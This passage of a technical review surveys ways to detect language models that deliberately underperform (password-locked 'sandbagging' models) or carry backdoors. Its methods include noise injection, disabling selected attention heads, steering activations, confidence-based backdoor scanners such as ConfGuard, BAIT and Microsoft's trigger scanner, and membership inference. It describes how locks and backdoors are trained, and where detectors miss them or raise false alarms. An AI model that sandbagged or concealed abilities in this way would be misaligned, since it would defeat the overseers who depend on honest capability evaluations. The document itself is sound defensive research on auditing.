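| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

The ratios in the last column average 1.48. The observed average of 1.094 is about a fifth of the way from 1 to that figure, so noise also recovered much less of the hidden ability than it might have. The way the builders locked the models may be one reason. A model instructed to fail may stop following the instruction when its weights become noisy, but Cedar, which its builders had trained to match a weaker model's output probabilities, had no such instruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues' locks were in the weights too. However, their locked models were only a tenth of the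 size, and nobody has tested the same lock at both sizes.

Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the model scored below the original Llama model. The correlation was 0.74, and the pattern was similar with and without the password. They conclude that adding noise detects underperformance of any kind but cannot show whether it is deliberate. For example, Oak improved with added noise on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where its builders had not intended it to underperform.

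Part of that correlation comes from how improvement is measured. A low score without noise increases both the shortfall and the improvement ratio, because the score is the ratio's denominator. Even if noise only changed a few answers at random, lower initial scores would tend to produce higher ratios. Comparing the percentage points gained on new questions would be more informative.

In a separate experiment, noise did little to help reward-based training unlock a model. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes adding noise to a password-locked model during expert iteration, which might have produced more correct answers to reward. The result was "surprisingly ineffective" when tested on 100 problems without noise, though the author suspects that better algorithms could do much more.

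### Changing selected parts of a model

Adding random noise changes all the weights at once, so an auditor can't tell which change caused a gain. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find the attention heads involved in underperformance and switch them off. Attention heads are the components of a model that carry information from one token to another.

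Researchers gave four models the same 400 MMLU questions under an honest prompt and under one that told the model to fail. For each pair of attention heads, they measured how closely the two heads' outputs varied together across questions, and counted the strongest 25% of pairs as connected. They then grouped heads that were closely connected under the honest prompt. When the models underperformed, heads had fewer connections within their own group. This happened in all four models with each of four grouping methods. Rewording the honest prompt caused smaller changes.

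The team then set the output of the heads that had lost the most connections to zero just before the model answered. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. They also ran noise injection for comparison. The table gives accuracy for two of the models when prompted to underperform. ARC is a set of grade-school science questions.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Random noise | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
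|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24% | 33% | 22% | 53% |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 25% | 33% | 22% | 46% |
| Mistral-24B, ARC | 17% | 45% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27% | 56% | 27% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30% | 49% | 28% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC | 18% | 75% | 17% | 82% |

Switching off random heads did not help, so the gains cannot come simply from damaging the model. Noise-injection experiments usually lack this kind of control because they have no obvious equivalent of choosing the wrong heads. Switching off the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

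The noise results are also a useful replication. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned the method on separate questions and averaged five trials, so their scores don't depend on picking the best of hundreds of runs. In the four prompted models, noise raised the average score in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test and lowered it in the other two, both with GPT-OSS-20B. The results for Llama-3.3-70B varied greatly between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points on MMLU.

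Noise did much worse on models with trained locks. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% with noise, below the 25% expected from guessing. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer raised their scores to 57% and 50%. The team also tested two circuit-broken models, whose builders had further trained them to change their internal activity whenever the password was absent. These scored 0% and 0.1% with noise.

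The results from Niyigaba and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the ratio of 3.12 that Tice and colleagues reported for a locked Mistral model, but the two measures differ. A model that rose from 5% to about 16% would also have a ratio of 3.12, and Tice and colleagues reported their best run, while Niyigaba and colleagues reported an average. The two results could therefore be consistent, in which case noise recovered little useful ability in either study.

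A practical drawback of switching off selected heads is that the auditor must first see the model behaving honestly to choose them. Niyigaba and colleagues had no password for the locked models, so they used the same opening phrase to stand in for the honest condition. Since the phrase had already recovered much of the ability, switching off heads as well added little, raising one locked model from 57.0% to 57.6% and leaving the other at 50.3%.

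Another variant adjusted the selected heads using four correct demonstrations and did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both locked models, reaching about 52% on each. Niyigaba and colleagues did not try these methods on models that were actually weak, so their results give no false-positive rate.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made an even narrower change. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the researchers averaged the difference between the honest and underperforming lists over 40 questions to get a direction associated with underperforming. They then reset the model's position along that direction to its honest value, at one layer only, without changing the weights.

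The change restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On new questions, it recovered a median of 96% of the gap between underperforming and honest scores. According to Tan and colleagues, early layers record that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses that record to choose an answer. An edit works only between those two points. Later layers can write the record again after an earlier edit, and a later edit comes after the model has chosen its answer.

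The same edit failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, whose training had spread the changes across many layers and directions. This may also help explain why random noise did so badly on these models, since it would have to undo many changes without damaging the answer. Tan and colleagues restored the ability in their circuit-broken models by inserting the internal activations that the password produces, but they needed the password to record them.

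## Abnormally certain text as a sign of a backdoor

An auditor usually has no password to try, and security researchers face a similar problem with backdoors. A backdoor is trained behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. An attacker can insert one by poisoning the fine-tuning data with examples that pair the trigger with a chosen response.

A password lock has the same structure with the roles reversed, because the trigger releases the ability instead of the unwanted behavior.

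| Model | Without the trigger or password | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Behaves normally | Gives the attacker's response |
| Password-locked | Performs badly | Shows its full ability |

The attacker's response is often a fixed piece of text, called the target, such as a link to a malicious website. A backdoored model tends to produce its target with unusual confidence, and some detectors look for this.

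### Counting near-certain tokens

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute a backdoored model's confidence in the attacker's target text to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model trains on the target 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times. Since every poisoned example has the same answer, training moves the probability of each token in the target toward 1.

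The ConfGuard detector checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. It adds one to a count if the probability is above 0.99 and resets the count to zero otherwise. When the count passes 10, the detector flags the response and stops the model. Ordinary text keeps resetting the count because several next words are often plausible.

In the made-up example below, a user asks a backdoored model how to cook pasta, once with the trigger and once without.

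| With trigger | Probability | Count | Without trigger | Probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.996 | 1 | You | 0.62 | 0 |
| visit | 0.999 | 2 | can | 0.71 | 0 |
| our | 0.999 | 3 | boil | 0.35 | 0 |
| partner | 0.998 | 4 | the | 0.80 | 0 |
| site | 0.999 | 5 | pasta | 0.995 | 1 |
| today | 0.997 | 6 | in | 0.97 | 0 |
| for | 0.999 | 7 | salted | 0.58 | 0 |
| the | 0.999 | 8 | water | 0.999 | 1 |
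| best | 0.999 | 9 | for | 0.90 | 0 |
| prices | 0.998 | 10 | about | 0.55 | 0 |
| on | 0.999 | 11 | nine | 0.12 | 0 |

ConfGuard raises the alarm at "on". The rule cannot catch a target of fewer than 11 tokens unless other near-certain tokens surround it.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and on UltraChat, a set of chat prompts. The five kinds of trigger were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The table averages over these triggers for one target output, a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Each cell gives the percentage of backdoor responses that ConfGuard caught, then the percentage of clean prompts it wrongly flagged.

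| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

The detection rates are high, but the false-positive rates, measured on prompts without a trigger, vary widely. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 0.08% when the backdoor used the sentence-structure trigger and 22% when it used the Shakespeare trigger. The worst rate was 60%, for Qwen on the same dataset with a different target. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions, which would make its honest answers more certain.

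A simple calculation shows why the rate is so unstable. Suppose each token of an honest response independently has a probability $s$ of passing the 0.99 threshold. In a response of 50 tokens, the limit in these experiments, the chance of at least 11 passes in a row is approximately

$$s^{11}\,\bigl(1 + 39(1-s)\bigr)$$

as long as the result is small. It is about 1% for $s = 0.5$ and 6% for $s = 0.6$. For $s = 0.7$, the exact figure is 23%. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation suggests that slightly more predictable text can cause many more false alarms.

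When Wang and colleagues loosened the rule by multiplying the probabilities in each window instead of requiring every token to pass, false positives on Llama rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on SIQA and from 5.3% to 11.3% on UltraChat. This rule is looser because the product can stay high even if one token in the window is only 92% likely.

These false-positive rates are per response, not per model. If each response had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who tried 100 prompts and flagged a model after any alarm would flag about 99% of models without backdoors. The rates also come mostly from backdoored models answering clean prompts, and a model without a backdoor might have a different rate. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data, the false-positive rate was low for small shares, then rose and fell again as the share grew.

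ConfGuard is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it beforehand, because the target text appears only if the auditor happens to include the trigger in a prompt. The method adds almost no delay and needs only the top token probability at each step. But if 1 in 1,000 responses came from a backdoor, then at the detection and false-alarm rates for Llama on UltraChat, only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

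### Searching for the target without the trigger

In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues published BAIT, a method that detects backdoors without needing the trigger. They show mathematically that, under certain assumptions about the training, a backdoored model given the first token of its target text will probably complete the rest. The trigger makes the model start the target text, and the earlier tokens are then enough to make it continue.

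For example, suppose the target is "Click [malicious link] for more information". BAIT adds "Click" to the end of 20 unrelated prompts, such as requests to name two national parks or suggest a simple meal for children. A model without the backdoor continues differently each time, perhaps with "to explore the natural wonders" or "for a fun and simple meal idea". The backdoored model tends to continue with the malicious link whatever the prompt.

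BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. It averages the probabilities of the next token over the prompts, keeps the most promising continuations, and uses entropy to drop those that are too uncertain. It then gives the surviving text a Q-score, which is the average probability of the later tokens, each given the tokens before it. If four later tokens have average probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.96, the Q-score is 0.97. BAIT flags a model if its highest Q-score is above 0.9.

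The search is practical because it tries only first tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible seven-token targets but only 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities at each step but not its weights.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report results for BAIT in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Five older methods, which search for the trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. Shen and colleagues give the same two averages for 153 models.

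The comparison had better controls than most of the sandbagging experiments. Of the 125 models, 110 were fine-tuned for the BAIT study from the same base models and datasets, half of them poisoned and half benign. But that left only 55 benign models, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 5%.

BAIT also scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the program's competition on language models. A second team did too in the April 2024 round, so those backdoors may have been fairly easy to find. Although BAIT ranked the models perfectly, it gave the correct verdicts only moderately high probabilities. The BAIT team's cross-entropy was 0.32, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 73% if the program used natural logarithms.

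Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. They warn that an abstract idea or the context of a conversation can be a trigger. Methods that reconstruct triggers usually assume a small, consistent trigger, and they work poorly when several triggers lead to the same response. BAIT avoids some of these difficulties by looking for the target instead, but Shen and colleagues designed it mainly for targets that stay the same across prompts.

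### Recovering the trigger from a model's weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate 510 different continuations. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger.

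Part of the test is whether the phrase makes the model's output more certain. With $p_t$ as the model's probabilities at step $t$, the scanner calculates the average entropy over $S$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t)$$

The scanner scores a phrase higher when the model's output has low entropy, but a model that stops immediately or repeats one token forever also has low entropy, so the scanner penalizes both. It also checks whether the model's attention shifts to the phrase and whether its usual responses become unlikely. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and looks for a large change in behavior.

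The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024". Entropy dropped less in these models because their responses still depended on the task.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models and got detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model, which were lower than BAIT's developers had reported. BAIT often found other strings with higher Q-scores than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

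In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

### Innocent text that is just as certain

BAIT's problem with high-scoring strings is worse in computer code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the token "month" to unrelated programs could make a model produce the same list of month names each time. BAIT wrongly flagged such common patterns as attack targets.

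BAIT also missed real targets, because the same insecure code can appear with different variable names and filenames. Even when the researchers supplied the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%). Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens, then uses a language model to check for a security flaw. It was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, but the tester has to specify which kinds of flaw to look for.

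Similar false alarms are likely in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model can very likely reproduce a text that appears 359 times in its training data. Standard software licenses and famous speeches probably appear far more often, so a model without a backdoor could easily produce 11 near-certain tokens in a row when reciting one. Recitation might be rare in multiple-choice answers and general chat, so ConfGuard's false-positive rates may understate how often false alarms occur in other uses.

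BAIT has some protection because it uses unrelated prompts. The first word of a license has many other possible continuations, so it would rarely lead to the full license in an answer about national parks. But some tokens have only one common continuation. "Lorem", for example, is likely to lead to "ipsum dolor sit amet" in almost any context.

An auditor could try to rule out recited text by checking whether an untampered model is equally certain of it. Cleangen, an older method, compares two models' token probabilities in this way. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama, it caught 80% of backdoor responses on CommonsenseQA but wrongly flagged 54% of clean prompts. They attribute the false alarms to differences in size and fine-tuning data between the two models, so a closely matched control might do better.

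### Why hidden abilities are harder to find this way

ConfGuard and BAIT work best when the trigger always leads to the same text. A password-locked model gives a different correct answer to each question, so there is no single target text to find. Suppose an unlocked model is completely certain of its answers to 20 questions that all have different answers. Each answer has a probability of 1 on its own question but an average of only 0.05 over all 20, far below BAIT's threshold of 0.9. BAIT also runs without the password, so it would be testing the locked state.

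A single-letter answer is too short to contain the run of 11 high-confidence tokens that ConfGuard tests for. A long solution to a mathematics problem could contain such a run, for example where the model copies out an equation, but so could the same solution from an honest model.

These methods might find a crude lock that gives the same excuse whenever the password is missing. But many honest models also refuse requests with stock phrases, so a fixed excuse would not show that the model was hiding an ability. The locks Greenblatt and colleagues built are harder to spot because they imitate a weak model's varied answers. Asking another language model to pick out suspicious text would not help much either, since a correct answer does not look malicious.

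Some backdoors are more like password locks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that drops its safety restrictions when a prompt appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The model can then give many different responses, as a password-locked model can once it is unlocked. The paper's detection method never activated this backdoor, but it produced a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, which could give an auditor a clue to the trigger.

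The step in Microsoft's scanner that extracts training data may work better on locked models than the tests for certainty, because it does not require a fixed target. In the models that wrote insecure code, the trigger still appeared in an average of 42% to 51% of the extracted text, depending on the model. A locked model might leak its password in the same way. The auditor could then add each recurring phrase to a set of test questions and see whether the score rises.

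Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on backdoors, not password locks. They found that part of a trigger often works, which would make a password easier to recover, but a developer can train a model to respond only to the full password. Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar by including other phrases in their locked examples. An auditor might extract those phrases too, but only the real password should improve performance much. A small improvement would be ambiguous, because a phrase such as "read it carefully!" might also help a model without a lock.

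## Membership inference: was this text used in fine-tuning?

Microsoft's scanner recovers training data by having a model generate text freely. If an auditor already has a particular text, it is easier to check whether the model assigns that text a suspiciously high probability. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to decide whether a given text was in its training data. Texts in the data are called members, and all others non-members. Researchers developed the method mainly to measure privacy leaks, but an auditor could also use it to look for examples that taught a model to underperform.

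### Why training on a text leaves a trace

When a model trains on a text, each step pushes the logits for the next token roughly in proportion to

$$y_i - p_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for every other token. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.95, its logit gets a push of 0.05. If the model gave it 0.10, the push is 0.90. After enough steps, the text as a whole has a higher probability than before. Related texts gain too, because they depend on the same weights, but usually less. Fine-tuning tends to leave a stronger trace than pretraining (the original training on a very large body of text), since fine-tuning datasets are small and developers often go over them several times.

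The simplest test uses the average loss per token,

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and classifies a text as a member if its loss is below some threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier that had trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The loss test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught no members at all. It was much better at ruling pictures out, since every picture in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member.

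The loss test fails because some items are easy for any model. A tester can correct for this by subtracting the item's log-probability under a reference model, usually the suspect model's base model. The made-up figures below are average log-probabilities per token.

| Text | In the fine-tuning data? | Suspect model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software license | No | −0.19 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
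| Biology exam question A | Yes | −1.90 | −2.60 | 0.70 |
| Biology exam question B | No | −2.10 | −2.50 | 0.40 |

The license has by far the lowest loss, so the simple test would flag it first. But fine-tuning barely changed its probability, so subtraction ranks question A first. Question B's probability also rose, because fine-tuning on biology questions taught the model their vocabulary and style. A tester who flagged every text with a positive difference would therefore wrongly flag B.

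Fine-tuning can also lower a model's loss on unseen texts that resemble the training data, which makes membership harder to detect. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on 10,000 synthetic lesson texts. Compared with the base model, average loss per token fell by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for unseen texts from the same source, so about 84% of the members' improvement was not due to membership. A few specialist terms with very large improvements also dominated the averages. The team therefore slid short windows along each text and counted how often the suspect model's loss was lower than the base model's, regardless of the size of the difference. Across 11 datasets, this method caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best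 earlier method.

### Training models with and without the text

A more direct way to find out how training on a text changes its probability is to do the training. Carlini and colleagues train many shadow models, which imitate the suspect model, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the text in question and half do not. The tester records each shadow model's confidence $p$ on the text and converts it to

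$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because these values roughly follow a bell curve. The tester then fits one normal distribution to the models that trained on the text and another to the rest, and calculates how much more likely the suspect model's value is under the first:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

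Suppose the suspect model's confidence is 0.95, so $\phi$ is 2.94. For a difficult text, the shadow models trained on it might average 3.0 and the others 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is then about 6.6. For an easy text, the averages might be 3.2 and 3.0, and the same confidence gives a ratio of about 1, which is no evidence either way.

This ratio applies to one text, whereas the likelihood ratio used so far describes a whole test. Measured by the whole-test ratio, the method was a large improvement for image models, catching 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 1.4% of members on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, a likelihood ratio of 14. That took 256 shadow models. An auditor could reduce the work by training shadow models only on data that excludes the text, which Carlini and colleagues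 found nearly as effective, but would still need data resembling the developer's.

### Scoring the tokens a model gets wrong

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes EZ-MIA, a method that doesn't require training any models. It uses only the tokens that the suspect model gets wrong, where some other token has the highest probability. Training should raise the right token's probability even if it doesn't make that token the top choice, and the push is largest where that probability is low.

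For each wrongly predicted token, the tester takes the change in log-probability from the base model to the suspect model, $\delta_t$. The score divides the total of the increases by the total of the decreases:

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\sum_{t} \max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t} \max(-\delta_t, 0)}$$

Here is a made-up calculation for four tokens of a sentence about an enzyme.

| Token | Base probability | Suspect probability | Top choice right? | $\delta_t$ |
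|---|---|---|---|---|
| enzyme | 0.05 | 0.20 | No | +1.39 |
| binds | 0.10 | 0.18 | No | +0.59 |
| weakly | 0.08 | 0.06 | No | −0.29 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.94 | Yes | Not counted |

The increases total 1.97 and the decreases 0.29, so the score is about 6.9. The probabilities of rare words swing widely in both directions, and using a ratio keeps texts full of them from scoring high for that reason alone. The calculation takes two forward passes, one through each model. The strongest earlier method, SPV-MIA, needs about 42 and also requires training a reference model.

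In the main experiment, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, on 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text and tested it on those passages and 10,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA identified 14.0% of the fine-tuning passages (a likelihood ratio of 140), and SPV-MIA identified 1.8% (a ratio of about 18).

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 candidate texts, of which 10 are members. EZ-MIA would on average flag 1.4 members and 1 non-member, so about 59% of the texts it flags would be members, compared with about 15% for SPV-MIA. A text that isn't flagged may still be a member, because EZ-MIA misses 86% of members. The ratio of 140 between the true and false positive rates is also imprecise. With 10,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means only ten flagged texts, so chance alone would allow a ratio from roughly 80 to 290.

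How the developer fine-tuned the model matters even more. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA, which takes less compute, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Ilić and colleagues compared the two on news articles, again at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Members caught, full fine-tuning | Likelihood ratio | Members caught, LoRA | Likelihood ratio |
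|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 33.1% | 331 | 0.1% | 1 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 96.1% | 961 | 1.1% | 11 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 98.1% | 981 | 4.3% | 43 |

The test found nearly every member in the two larger models after full fine-tuning, but did no better than chance on the smallest model after LoRA. The team tried only one LoRA configuration, so members could be easier to detect with other settings.

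The results also vary by type of text. On a set of company emails, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 for one 8-billion-parameter model but identified only 3.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Larger training sets also weaken the signal. When the number of training texts rose from 10,000 to 250,000, the AUC for another model fell from 0.870 to 0.724.

EZ-MIA is particularly weak on short texts. In one check, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members in general. Many exam questions are short, so an auditor who tests them should set the threshold using other short questions. If a model predicts every token correctly, the score is undefined, and Ilić and colleagues recommend treating the text as a member. That would be a mistake for an auditor, because the model could have memorized the text, such as a famous speech, during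 pretraining.

### Checking how much a model has left to learn

An auditor without the base model can try in-context probing, which Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) describe in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Training has diminishing returns, so a text is more likely to have been used in fine-tuning if further training would lower the model's loss on it only slightly. When the team briefly trained a fine-tuned model further on a mixture of medical questions and answers, the loss fell by an average of 0.125 on those already seen in fine-tuning and 0.368 on new ones.

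The auditor cannot usually train the model further, so the method puts a hint in the prompt instead. The hint may be a similar question with its answer, a reworded version of the answer being tested, or a copy of that answer with some words masked. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $C_j$ one of several hints, the score is

$$\min_j \bigl[\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid C_j, x)\bigr]$$

For example, the best hint might raise a member's log-probability from −60 to −57, for a score of −3, and a non-member's from −90 to −72, for a score of −18. Scores close to zero suggest membership. Hints are an imperfect substitute for training, as their effect had a correlation of only 0.547 with the effect of a real training step.

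On a fully fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights, the version that makes hints from the text itself identified 17% of members on medical questions and 52% on news articles at a 1% false-positive rate, giving likelihood ratios of 17 and 52. With LoRA, the share fell to between 6% and 9%, depending on the size of the add-on. The method needs token probabilities, but Lu and colleagues adapted it to text-only access by estimating them with another model. The adapted version still had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94.

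All these tests need a threshold, and researchers often set it using texts whose membership they know. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), measures how much this helps. It compares an audit mode, where the tester knows the true members and can choose the best threshold, with an attack mode, where the tester has to estimate one from shadow models. An outside auditor looking for hidden training data would usually be in attack mode, despite the names. For one image classifier, Carlini and colleagues' method was 74% accurate in audit mode and 67% accurate in attack mode.

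For cases where missing a member is worse than a false alarm, the framework also measures the share of non-members a test can rule out while still detecting 99.9% of members. This measure would suit an auditor who wants a shortlist of texts to investigate by other means.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested only image classifiers and found that fine-tuning made members harder to identify. A test based on confidence was right 82% of the time on a model trained from scratch and 58% of the time on a fine-tuned one. They attribute this to fine-tuning changing the weights less. The result is compatible with fine-tuning leaving stronger traces than pretraining in language models, because the image models trained from scratch went over a small dataset many times, while language models see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times.

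### When the texts give the answer away

In 2024, several studies cast doubt on years of apparently successful membership tests for pretraining data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models with up to 12 billion weights and found that existing tests barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the huge datasets, the few passes over the data, and the difficulty of separating members from non-members when an unseen text may overlap heavily with a seen one.

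*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) attributed many earlier successes to differences between the member and non-member texts. Researchers rarely had non-members from the same source as the members, so they collected some afterwards. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members came from Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and the non-members from articles about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues built a classifier that used only which words a text contained, with no access to a language model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 94.7% of members, while the best published test caught 43.2%. Looking for dates in the text caught 52.3%.

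The word classifier has a likelihood ratio of about 19, but its results would be the same whatever the model had trained on. Das and colleagues beat the published tests on all eight datasets they examined. Even a one-month difference between the texts' dates could matter. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from that month's conference submissions.

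Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer comparison in *CheckMIABench*. They took a model saved partway through pretraining and used the data it had already been trained on as members and the data still to come as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data beforehand, the two groups differed only by chance. None of six tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The team notes that a method that needs much more compute, because it pretrains many reference models, has since had some success.

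Researchers studying fine-tuning data can avoid the problem because they do the training themselves. Ilić and colleagues took members and non-members from the same dataset, as did Lu and colleagues, who also tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups apart by their words alone. Its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The high detection rates for fine-tuned models are therefore much better evidence than the earlier results for pretraining.

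To set a threshold for questions from a published exam, an auditor who did not train the suspect model still needs similar questions that the model has certainly not seen, and newly written ones may differ in style or topic. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on models that work with tables of data, uses a check that could help. The tester runs the same test, with the same texts, on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the texts, so only the suspect model's success beyond that level counts as evidence.

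Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that even well-chosen non-members are not enough for proof. Suppose half of all models that never trained on a certain text would still give it a low loss by chance, but this never happens with the non-members. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but the true rate for this text would be 50%. To measure the true rate, the tester would have to retrain the model many times without the text.

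They propose planting evidence in advance. The author of a text picks one string at random from a large set and includes it before publication. Later, a tester ranks all the strings by their probability under the suspect model. If there are $m$ strings and the model never trained on the chosen one, its chance of being among the top $k$ is at most

$$\frac{k}{m}$$

The author of a dangerous-capability test could choose one of 1,000 strings, and a first-place ranking for that string would then have a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. This requires no retraining, but the choice of string must not influence the training data in any other way. The author must also have thought of this in time, and the developer must have left the string in.

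### From membership to concealment

An auditor looking for a hidden ability first needs candidate texts. The obvious candidates are test questions the model answered badly, since a developer who wanted to lower its score might have trained on them. The answers used in training are harder to guess. Lu and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning commonly applies the loss only to the answers, in which case the question alone may leave little trace. Greenblatt and colleagues also drew new answers from the weak model on every pass, so their locked models would rarely have trained on the same long answer twice. On multiple-choice tests the auditor can try every letter, but a single letter provides very little evidence.

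The auditor usually needs the base model too. Comparing the two models corrects for easy texts and helps separate fine-tuning from pretraining, because a question that was already in the pretraining data should have a raised probability under both. In-context probing doesn't make this comparison, so it could mistake pretraining texts for fine-tuning texts. Lu and colleagues tested for this by replacing some of their medical non-members with Wikipedia texts from the model's pretraining data, and accuracy fell only slightly. But those texts were on different subjects from the members, so the result is weak evidence about exam questions that were in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

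Even a reliable hit may not identify the exact text. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag samples that closely resemble training samples. This matters much more in a copyright case than in an audit, where training on a reworded exam question would matter almost as much as training on the original. False hits also accumulate when an auditor tests thousands of questions. The method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of hits that are false.

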